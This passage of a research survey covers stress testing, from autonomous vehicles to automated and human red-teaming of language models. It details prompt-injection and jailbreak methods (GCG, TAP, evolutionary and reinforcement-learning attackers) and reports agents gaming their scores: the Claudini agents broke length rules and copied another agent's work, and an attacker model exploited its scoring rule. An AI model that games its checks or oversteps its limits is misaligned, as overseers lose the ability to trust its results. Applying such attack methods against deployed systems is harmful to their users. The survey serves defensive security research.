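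The network found more likely collisions than tree search did in all three scenes tested. In the first, its best collision had a total reward of −62, compared with −131 for tree search. Much of that gap came from small sensor errors that tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, tree search's reward was −71, still below the network's.

The network was much faster than tree search on the hard scenes, but not on the easy one. Koren and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. That is true in the first scene, where the network needed 800,000 steps and tree search 491 million. In the second, the easy one, tree search needed only 1.85 million, so the network's 800,000 was 43% of the total for tree search. These tree-search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the steps needed for confidence in the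 result. A single run took an average of about 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scene and 18,500 in the second.

Their network also needed to read the simulation's state, so this version of AST would not have worked on the FAA's sealed program. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed this requirement with a recurrent network, which keeps its own memory of the disturbances it has chosen. They also gave it the starting positions and speeds as an input, so testers can train one network for a range of scenes, for example with the car starting anywhere from 26 to 44 metres away, instead of a new one for each distance.

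### Repeated and unavoidable failures

In two of the three crosswalk scenes, the pedestrian walked into the path of a car that could do little to avoid a collision. Only the other scene exposed a fault in the driving program, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. Lee and colleagues had introduced the likelihood term to keep the search away from unavoidable accidents, but it works only if those accidents are less likely than avoidable ones.

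*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used ordinary AST to search for 25 failures in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 were of the same kind, with a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues' first remedy was to count a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a published set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, specify how hard a car should brake and how much distance it should keep in a dangerous situation. In a scene with one car and one pedestrian, ordinary AST mostly found collisions in which the car had behaved properly. With the new definition, in most of the collisions it found, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one of them, sensor errors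 led the car to drive straight at the pedestrian without stopping.

Some of this improvement follows from the definition, which excludes blameless collisions. The rules also need settings for braking force and reaction time, and different settings would lead the search to different failures.

The second remedy adds a reward for failures whose paths differ from those already found. In the scene with two cars, the 25 failures then included four in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which one car followed the other too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. Because the extra reward can rank an unusual failure above a likelier one, the search is no longer purely for the most likely failure, but engineers who have to fix a car will usually prefer several different faults to 25 versions of one.

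### Cheap and detailed simulators

AST needs many thousands of simulator steps, which is a problem when each step models cameras, laser sensors and the full driving software. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search a faster simulator for failures and then adapt those failures to the detailed one.

The researchers start the detailed simulator a few steps before the collision found in the low-compute simulator, and train the search network from there. Once the network finds a collision, they move the starting point further back, until the network can produce a failure from the beginning of the scene. If they move back five times in a row without finding a failure, they discard the original collision as an error of the low-compute simulator.

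In one test, the simple simulator advanced in steps of half a second and the detailed one in tenths of a second. A direct search of the detailed simulator took 44,800 steps to find a failure. The new method took 25,600 steps in the simple simulator and then 19,760 in the detailed one. This total is slightly higher than the direct search's, so the method saves time only when simple steps take much less computing time than detailed ones. The largest saving came with a detailed model of laser sensing, where the number of detailed steps fell from 135,000 to 6,330.

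They also tried the method on DriveSim, an industrial simulator from the chip company NVIDIA. The method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The car still used the simple driving program from the crosswalk studies, so the result shows that AST can run on an industrial simulator, but not that it can find faults in a commercial car. The method may also miss failures that don't occur in the simpler simulator, such as those that depend on sensor details that simulator leaves out.

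### From disturbances to prompts

Language models have no wind or sensor noise, so researchers applying AST to them must decide what counts as a disturbance and how to measure its likelihood. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats text as the disturbance. An attacking model and a target model take turns continuing an ordinary Reddit conversation, and a failure occurs when the conversation becomes unsafe.

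Likelihood becomes a measure of how natural the attacking model's text is. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, and is low for ordinary sentences and high for strings of unrelated words. The reward is

$$R=\alpha\,U(s')+\zeta\,U(a,s')+\gamma\,\frac{\log p(a\mid s)}{\text{length of }a},$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the attacking model's text and $s'$ is the target's reply. $U$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how unsafe the text is, from a separate model called Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the reply alone. The second scores it together with the attacking text, because two harmless passages can be offensive in combination. The third is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

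During training, the attacking model writes two continuations and the target replies to each. The algorithm then shifts the attacking model towards the continuation with the higher reward. Lee and colleagues made failure the first priority and likelihood the second, but here the two trade off. A higher $\gamma$ produces more natural text and fewer unsafe replies.

The probability $p(a \mid s)$ is how likely the target model itself is to write the text, which is only a rough guide to how likely a person is to write it. In the crosswalk studies, by contrast, the engineers had a separate model of how pedestrians move.

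In the main experiment, the target was the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta had not yet trained to act as a chatbot. Hardy and colleagues compared their attacking model with four other sources of text, including AdvPrompter, an earlier method for training an attacking model, and a model fine-tuned on prompts known to produce toxic text. The ASR here is the share of the target's replies that Llama Guard rated as more likely unsafe than not.

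| Source of the attacking text | Mean log perplexity | ASR per reply |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Model with no extra training | 3.07 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter's success rate at eliciting unsafe replies (ASR) is 5.3 times that of the next best source, the fine-tuned model, but its text is slightly less natural. Hardy and colleagues also report that their text is 2.1 times more likely, though that figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, not the fine-tuned model.

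The results come from a single training run. Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the attacking model may partly have learned to produce text that Llama Guard scores too highly.

Hardy and colleagues found that more natural text succeeded more often, whichever method produced it. But when they trained the attacking model only to elicit unsafe replies, its text became less natural. The likelihood term therefore helps keep the text natural, which the search for failures would not do by itself.

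They also used the attacks to train GPT-2, an older model with no safety training. The average unsafety score of GPT-2's replies fell by roughly half, but the score of the whole conversation, including the attacking text, fell by only 12–15%.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that drive a simulated car by reading a description of the traffic and choosing an action, such as braking or changing lanes. The disturbances include missing sensor readings, noise and changes to the order of the details in the description. The paper uses tree search to look for combinations of disturbances that make the model choose inconsistent actions when asked several times, or that lead to a crash.

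Chakraborty and colleagues' reward has no likelihood term, so losing one sensor counts the same as losing another, even if one of them hardly ever fails. They point out that testers could add a penalty for rare faults. The driving task has only 240 combinations for each traffic situation, so a tester could try them all. The researchers estimate that doing so for 20 situations would take 24,000 model responses and could cost more than $100.

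*ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses the problem of repeated failures by searching for failure modes, which are recurring patterns of wrong answers with a common cause, rather than single wrong answers. Most automated attacks on language models also lack a likelihood term.

### The likeliest failure and the failure rate

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that no single failure can be more probable than the most likely one, so its probability is an upper bound for each of the others. The total probability of failure can be much higher. Suppose the most likely path to a collision has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other paths each have half that probability. The chance of a collision is then about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the probability of the most likely path. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and reinforcement learning can settle on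 one that is more likely than similar failures but not the most likely overall.

Estimating the total takes a different method. Importance sampling, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes, also makes failures more common in the simulator, but it corrects for having done so:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i\text{ leads to failure}\}.$$

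Here $p$ is the real probability of a disturbance, $q$ is the probability the tester gave it in the simulator, and $N$ is the number of runs. Suppose ice covers a road on one day in 1,000, and a tester puts ice in half of 1,000 simulated drives. The car crashes in 100 of the 500 icy drives and in none of the others. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated probability of a crash is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%.

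AST has no such correction, because the algorithm changes its choices as it learns and spends most of its runs near failures it has already found. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer say that AST is not meant to estimate the total probability of failure. The same caution applies to adaptive searches of language models. *CART* (2026), which compares an adaptive search with a replay of fixed prompts, warns that the share of tests it spends on each kind of failure does not estimate how common that failure is in the real world.

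AST also does not prove that a system is safe. Lee and colleagues' search ended without a near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether no near-collision was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Formal verification can settle such questions with a mathematical proof that covers every case, but it rarely scales to large systems. Even a perfect search would cover only what the simulator contains. The simulated pilots always obeyed, so no search could show what happens when a pilot ignores an instruction.

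### Chance and malice

AST's likelihood term is useful when a language model's users mean no harm, because developers want to know which ordinary conversations go wrong. It is misleading when users are attackers, because the suffixes that GCG finds usually look like random characters. AST would rank them among the least likely failures, even though an attacker can easily paste one in.

Likelihood matters to an attacker when the defence checks for it. Some filters block text with high perplexity, which stops many adversarial suffixes, and Hardy and colleagues give this as one reason to search for natural prompts. The attacker's problem still differs from the one AST solves, because text that scores just below the filter's threshold gets through and making it more natural gains the attacker nothing. To imitate this attacker, a tester should set a limit on perplexity and search for the most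 damaging text within it.

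## Automated attackers that learn from the target's responses

A tester who wants to imitate an attacker can drop AST's likelihood term and search for any attack that succeeds. Many programs now search for attacks on language models this way. Some adapt the gradient attacks that worked on images, and others use one language model to attack another. Nasr and colleagues argue that most of these programs run the same loop but carry out its steps differently.

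### The common loop

An automated attacker proposes candidate inputs, sends them to the system under test and scores the responses. It then selects which candidates to keep and updates whatever it uses to propose the next batch. It repeats these steps until an attack succeeds or the attack budget runs out.

Suppose a tester wants an email assistant to print the word HACKED. An attacking model writes four emails. The assistant ignores the instruction in three of them, but its summary of the fourth mentions that the sender wants a particular word printed. A judge scores the first three 1 and the fourth 4. The program keeps the fourth and gives it to the attacking model, along with the assistant's reply, to generate four new versions. No email has worked yet, so counting only successes would not have distinguished the fourth email from the others.

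The families of attack differ mainly in what they update. A gradient attack changes the text one token at a time. A search attack changes the collection of past attempts it uses to build new ones. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights, and in the newest family an AI agent rewrites the attack algorithm. Nasr and colleagues count human attackers as a family too, since people also try something, look at the result and revise.

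### Gradient attacks

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) needs the target model's weights. It starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens and a phrase for the model to produce, usually the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. It scores each suffix with a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that phrase.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a step works. The program represents each token as a list of 0s with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. It calculates how small changes in those numbers would affect the loss, and uses the result to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries these on the model and keeps the best.

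The program has to test the shortlisted token swaps because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. A token cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the attack has to replace it with another token, and the effect may be nothing like the gradient's prediction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens has two million possible single swaps, so a shortlist of a few hundred helps only if the gradient is a reasonable guide to their effects.

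A second problem is that the attack searches over tokens, but the target receives text and may split it into different tokens. The suffix the target processes can therefore differ from the one that worked during the search. Hofer and colleagues discard any candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back.

The target phrase is also a stand-in for what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak it is a fair one, because a model that begins by agreeing will often go on to answer. Hijacking an agent requires a particular action with the right details, such as the correct address on an email. As Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject*, a model can become more agreeable without getting closer to taking that action. Hofer and colleagues tried using the exact command for the action as GCG's target, but this did worse than using a sentence that promised to carry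 it out.

Researchers tested GCG, a gradient-based attack, on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. Each search optimised 30 tokens placed around the attacker's instruction, running for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. On Qwen3-4B, the better of two versions succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. They then replaced the gradient with random token choices on two of the four task suites. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for the original, so the gradient had contributed little or nothing.

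An attacker without the target's weights could run GCG on an open model and try the resulting suffix on the target. Hofer and colleagues tested this with suffixes that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes worked in about a quarter to a third of attempts on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Evolutionary search

Search attacks edit whole texts and don't need gradients. Nasr and colleagues divide theirs into three parts. The controller stores past attempts and selects which ones to build on. The mutator, a language model, reads those attempts and their results and writes new ones. The scorer runs each new attempt against the target and rates the result.

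Software testers use an older form of this method to look for ordinary mistakes. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants that recommend places to drivers. Each test starts as a list of features, such as the kind of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating, the tone and any misspellings. A language model turns the list into a request, the assistant answers, and a fitness score measures how well the answer fits the request. The search favours requests whose answers fit poorly.

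The program makes new tests by crossover and mutation. In crossover, two lists exchange a feature, so requests for an Italian restaurant and a German bar become requests for a German restaurant and an Italian bar. In mutation, one list changes at random, so the restaurant might become a bakery. The program keeps a population of 20 tests and removes any request that is nearly the same as another.

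The navigation tests allowed 11.7 million combinations of features, and each run tried about 1,000. Across these tests and a separate set on safety, Sorokin and colleagues' method found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with, including random testing.

A language model can make better changes than these blind swaps because it can read the target's reply and guess why an attempt failed. It still needs a useful score. If the score is only yes or no, 30 failed attempts all get zero, and the controller has no reason to prefer one to another. Nasr and colleagues therefore used ratings from 1 to 10. They also considered the common method of scoring attempts by the probability the target assigned to the desired output, but judged it no more useful for this search.

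Even with a good scoring method, a search can get stuck if the controller keeps only the highest-scoring attempts. Suppose three short attempts score 6, 5 and 5, and a long one scores 3. A controller that keeps the best three drops the long one and builds every later attempt from the short ones. If short attempts can never score above 6, the search won't improve further, even though a few revisions might have raised the long one's score to 9.

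MAP-Elites, the method Nasr and colleagues chose for their controller, avoids this by dividing the attempts into a grid and keeping the best one in each cell. In the example, the short attempt with a score of 6 and the long one with a score of 3 would both survive because they fall in different cells. The team's grid sorted attempts by length and by how much they differed from others. The controller also kept several separate populations, called islands, and gave the mutator some random attempts as well as the best ones.

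Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact algorithm matters much. They also tried a simple search with a single pool of attempts, but chose MAP-Elites because it did better in a few settings. Where their search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. Results varied a lot from run to run, so several short searches would probably find more attacks than a single long search.

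Their search used many formats, languages and encodings without being specifically prompted to, but at a glance they noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet. The search seems better at finding wording that gets past a given defence than at inventing a new kind of attack.

### Tree search and leaderboards

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also has a language model write the attacks, but it organises them as a tree. It starts several separate lines of attack. At each level, the attacking model writes a few variations on every remaining line, the target responds to each, and an evaluator model scores the responses. The program then keeps only the highest-scoring lines. Each line has its own conversation history, so the attacking model has access to the earlier attempts and replies that led to the current one.

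Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with three starting lines, three variations on each surviving line, at most eight survivors and five levels, or roughly 100 candidates, compared with about 200,000 for one of their GCG searches. TAP still did better on Qwen3-4B, with an ASR of 45.2% per attempt compared with GCG's 24.1%. A search for a single task took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor, but that comparison excludes the price of the calls to GPT-5, which wrote the attacks. Against GPT-5 as the target, TAP's ASR was under 5%.

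The choice of attacking model made a large difference. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, the ASR of attacks written for a single task on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, and the ASR of injections meant to work across many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. A low ASR from TAP may therefore mean only that the attacking model was too weak.

Some attacking models also refuse to attack. GPT-5-mini sometimes returned nothing, a polite refusal, or an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues found that about 47% of outcomes were empty or refused attacks. The share fell to about 23% after they revised the instructions and the scoring. A tester who does not check for refusals could mistake them for evidence that the target is secure.

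*AutoDojo* replaces the tree with a leaderboard and gives the attacker less information. The attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as a hotel review. It never sees the agent's output, only how many times the text worked, much as a thief who redirects payments could count those that arrive.

Counting successes is still more useful than recording a single yes or no. Suppose ten different user requests would lead an agent to read the same review. A text that hijacks the agent on three of them ranks above one that does so once, and the search can build on it. The count also favours text that works whatever the user asks, which the attacker needs because it cannot know the request in advance. If every text scores zero, however, the leaderboard cannot guide the search.

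The search starts with published attacks, which the program scores to fill the leaderboard. A language model called the optimiser reads the top five entries, considers what kind of defence might produce those scores, and recommends a change. It then writes one new injection using a menu of general strategies. The program tests the injection and adds the result to the leaderboard. If recent attempts have not improved, the program makes the optimiser change strategy. The search lasts six rounds.

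*AutoDojo* compares its attack with four earlier methods, two of which use reinforcement learning, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. All had the same number of trials against the target. With no defence in place, *AutoDojo* had an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.4%, and the best of the others had 23.1%. The comparison favours *AutoDojo* in two ways. Its leaderboard started with attacks from two of the four earlier methods, so it could build on their results. The trial budget, which suits a six-round search, may also be too small to train an attacking model. Chen and colleagues followed the original training procedure for RL-Hammer, one of the two reinforcement learning attacks, and allowed it 3,900 queries.

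### Reinforcement learning

A search changes the attacking model's input but not the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, making it more likely to write the kind of attack that has scored well.

In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model sends a candidate to the defended system, reads the reply and the score, and tries again. A session consists of five tries, and its score is the best of the five. The attacking model runs 32 independent sessions for each attack. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares the sessions with one another. Chen and colleagues give the formula for a group of $K$ scores:

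$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}$$

$R_i$ is the score of session $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its relative advantage, the number of standard deviations by which that score is above or below the group's average. With only four sessions, scoring 1, 2, 2 and 7, the calculation goes as follows.

| Session | Score | Difference from the mean of 3 | Relative advantage |
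|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 7 | +4 | +1.71 |

The standard deviation is the square root of (4 + 1 + 1 + 16)/4, or 2.35. The update makes the attacking model more likely to repeat what it wrote in session 4 and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others, especially session 1. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model. Chen and colleagues' version also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

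Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less compute but makes every score relative. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.1 give the last session an advantage of +1.73, slightly more than a score of 7 earned in the example above. This helps early on, when every attempt is poor and the model needs to learn from small improvements. But a chance difference in a judge's scores can also change the model as much as a real improvement.

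If every session fails with the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This happens often when success is rare and the score records only success or failure. If one try in 1,000 works, 32 sessions of five tries each will contain no success about 85% of the time.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by having a second language model compare each new attempt with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. That estimate becomes part of the score, so two failed attempts rarely score the same. *PISmith* (2026) instead encourages the attacking model to keep its attempts varied and gives more weight to the rare successes.

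Chen and colleagues tested each part of their method on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using an attacking model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 260 queries for each combination of tasks. The figures are attack success rates over those combinations.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without updates to the attacking model | 88.3% | 19.4% |
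| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

On the easier target, generating many attempts and keeping the best worked nearly as well as training the model. On the harder target, training and comparisons together doubled the attack success rate. An evolutionary search with the same budget and models reached 13.9% on GPT-5-nano, but almost matched the full method on two small open models.

This is decent evidence that learning helps on harder targets, but weaker evidence that it beats search in general. Nasr and colleagues had not released their search code, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version, which may be worse than the original. Chen and colleagues also list TAP at 36.6% on Qwen3-4B, below the 42.5% for their own method. The TAP figure matches Hofer and colleagues' result with GPT-5-mini as the attacking model. With GPT-5 as the attacking model, TAP reached 44.6%, which would have put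 it slightly ahead.

A trained attacking model may also settle on one successful attack and repeat it. One odd pattern kept appearing in Chen and colleagues' suffixes and worked on up to 70 task combinations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trace it to the examples they had given the attacking model. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy in which the model writes a series of attacks and is rewarded for making each one different from the last. The attacks were then nearly as varied as those of an untrained model answering a single prompt.

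Training a separate attacker for each defended model takes more work than reusing one set of attacks, but it can change which defence looks better. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did this with GRPO in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence that did better against fixed prompt injections did worse when each faced an attacker trained against it.

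### A sudden improvement

Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, checks incoming text by asking a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably interfered with that instruction, and the defence flags the text. A successful attack therefore has to let the detector repeat the key and still change what the main model does.

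At first, the system refused the attacking model's simple attempts, and nearly all of them scored equally low. About halfway through training, the model found a few that partly worked, and within a few more rounds it had refined them into a precise attack on this defence. Scores rose more gradually against other defences.

GRPO's relative scores may help explain the jump, since the first attempt that scores higher than the equal failures in its group gets a large advantage. A tester who stopped before the jump would have reported that the defence held, so a flat curve is poor evidence that an attacker has reached its limit.

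### Attackers that exploit the scoring rule

An automated attacker maximises its score, whether or not the score reflects a real success. In one run against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model was supposed to make the target output a word it would not otherwise have produced. Nasr and colleagues scored each attempt by the probability the target assigned to that word, and let the attacking model choose both the word and the text around it. The attacking model learned to fill the text with many copies of one string and choose that string as the word. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so the attack scored very well but revealed nothing about StruQ.

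The scoring rule caused this problem, and a better one would have specified the word in advance. Nasr and colleagues advise testers to keep the score close to real success and to read the attacks as well as the numbers. They checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Flawed scores can also mislead a search without any cheating. TAP's evaluator often predicted success for attacks on Qwen3-4B that then failed. AgentDojo based its final check on what the agent had done, so these errors did not inflate the reported ASR, but they probably led TAP to keep weak lines of attack and drop better ones.

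### AI agents that write attack algorithms

In all these methods, people design the algorithm and a computer runs it. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a setup in which a coding agent edits a program for training a model, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. *Claudini* (2026) applies the idea to white-box attacks, with the agent writing the algorithm that searches for attacks rather than the attacks themselves.

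The agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments) starts with a library of 33 published attack algorithms and their results. It also has a script that runs any new algorithm with a fixed amount of computation and reports the average loss. In each round, the agent reads the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it and studies the outcome. Every new algorithm goes into the library.

In the first experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeds if the model classifies a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of these, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The paper reports the algorithm with the highest success rate from each run of 100,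 so luck probably raised those figures somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 11 to 13 requests out of 40.

In the second experiment, the agent had to find short inputs that made three small models output random strings of ten tokens. Because the strings had no meaning, the task tested little besides how well an algorithm searches. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The goal was to make it output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after an automatic tuning program had adjusted its settings.

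The agent had never worked on that model or that task, so its algorithm was not specific to the training models. The algorithm still needed Meta-SecAlign's weights to find each attack, so an outsider could not use it directly against a closed product.

It also wasn't better on every model. On new random strings, its loss averaged 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned rival. But on Llama-2-7B its loss was 4.49, worse than the 3.05 of a tuned version of plain GCG, even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

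To test how much the agent relied on earlier research, the team ran it again with only GCG in its library. Its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 algorithms. If these figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, a typical token in the target string had a probability of about 12% with the small library and 89% with the full one. GPT-5.5 also did much worse without the full library, with a loss of 6.03 compared with 1.06. Both agents could still look up earlier research on the internet, where Claude found another published method.

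Most of the progress came from combining published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. *Claudini* describes the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and suggests that giving them more freedom to run small experiments might produce more original algorithms.

The agents also gamed their scores. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and reused its previous best suffix. The loss on the training request fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on held-out requests. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could place the target string in the input, so that the model only had to repeat it. In another run, it found a second agent's work on the same computers and started to copy it. The researchers had to step in to stop both shortcuts,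 and they restarted the run with the copying from an earlier point.

*Claudini* also complicates Hofer and colleagues' finding that random choices do as well as gradients. They cite RAILS, a method without gradients, as further evidence. But on *Claudini*'s random strings, RAILS had an average loss of 13.01 and the gradient-based GCG 4.43, so gradients appear to help a great deal there. They may still be of little use for injections, because a model has to produce a random string token by token, whereas an agent can obey an injection after many different replies. *Claudini* warns that a method which does badly on random strings may still be a good jailbreak.

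The paper argues that every new defence should at least withstand attacks found in this way. That is reasonable for a defence built into an open model, but to test a product that combines a closed model with filters and tools, testers need a version of the method that works without access to the weights. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks in ordinary language. After each edit, the program runs against several models and three judges score the results. The agent sees which techniques worked on which models, and keeps or reverses the edit according to the score. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) extends automated attack discovery to commercial coding agents.

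### How the families compare

| Family | Access needed | Cost in these studies | Diversity of findings | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | The target's weights | About 1.5 hours on one graphics processor for each task (Hofer and colleagues) | Low: mostly strings of unrelated tokens, which rarely work on other model families | The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of swapping a token |
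| Search with a language model | Replies, or at least a count of successes | Roughly 100 candidates for TAP, and up to 800 queries for Nasr and colleagues | Moderate to high if the controller protects variety, though mostly known strategies | A weak or unwilling attacking model, or a score that cannot separate near misses from hopeless attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | Scored attempts, and computation to train the attacking model | Up to 260 queries for each combination of tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Low unless the reward includes variety | No successes to learn from, or a score that the model can exploit |
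| Agents that write algorithms | Whatever the algorithm needs, which for *Claudini* means weights | About 100 experiments in each run, plus the cost of the agent | Two runs on one target found quite different algorithms, mostly from known parts | Improving the training score without improving the attack |

Reinforcement learning often has more access to the target than it needs in theory. For example, Nasr and colleagues included in their scores the probability that the target gave to particular words, which many commercial products do not reveal.

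The resources these methods need are also hard to compare. A GCG candidate needs one quick calculation on a model that the tester already has. A TAP candidate needs a full reply from the target, plus calls to two other models. An agent may spend days developing an algorithm, which then takes no more computation to run than the published ones. Training an attacker also requires work up front, so it makes more sense for a tester who will attack the same system many times than for one who needs a single successful attack.

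## Human attackers: expert teams and public competitions

In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid experienced testers to attack four defences whose developers had reported very low attack success rates. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave a tester an ordinary chat window and 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. If the tester got only part of an answer, a second person started from scratch. A reviewer and a language model checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected one, a third person could try.

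The team compared the testers with six automated attacks. ASR here is the share of requests on which an attack succeeded. The automated column counts a request as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | ASR, people | ASR, automated attacks | Average time of a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
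| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 16.5 minutes |

People did better than the automated attacks against every defence, but they could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack with several turns, because its code was not yet available. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the testers' skill and how much from the longer conversations. The automated scores were still a poor guide to what people could do. Cygnet had held up better than RR against automated attacks, yet people broke Cygnet more often than RR.

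### What people add

People can invent new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no such invention in their automated search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. New ideas explain only some of the successes. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts, and the next two were forms of persuasion that earlier papers had described. How well an entrant carried out a strategy probably mattered more than which one they chose.

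Attackers do better when they fit the attack to its surroundings. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so an entrant who reads the conversation can look for a request that would seem to belong there. Attacking models can read the conversation too, but people have long practice at judging what will sound plausible.

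An attacker's skill depends on knowing the subject. Li and colleagues tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. Their testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to break the model within the 30-minute limit, so the team lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined.

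People also carry ideas from one target to the next. One entrant in Dziemian and colleagues' competition wrote an attack that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A program that starts afresh on each target would have had to rediscover the idea each time.

Attacks that beat stronger models transfer to weaker ones more often than the reverse. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. A tester with only a few hours of expert time may learn more by using them on the strongest model available.

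### The US agent-hijacking exercise

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published the exercise in which new prompt injections raised the ASR from 11% to 81%. The new version of Claude it tested resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, so with those attacks alone CAISI would have recorded a large improvement in security.

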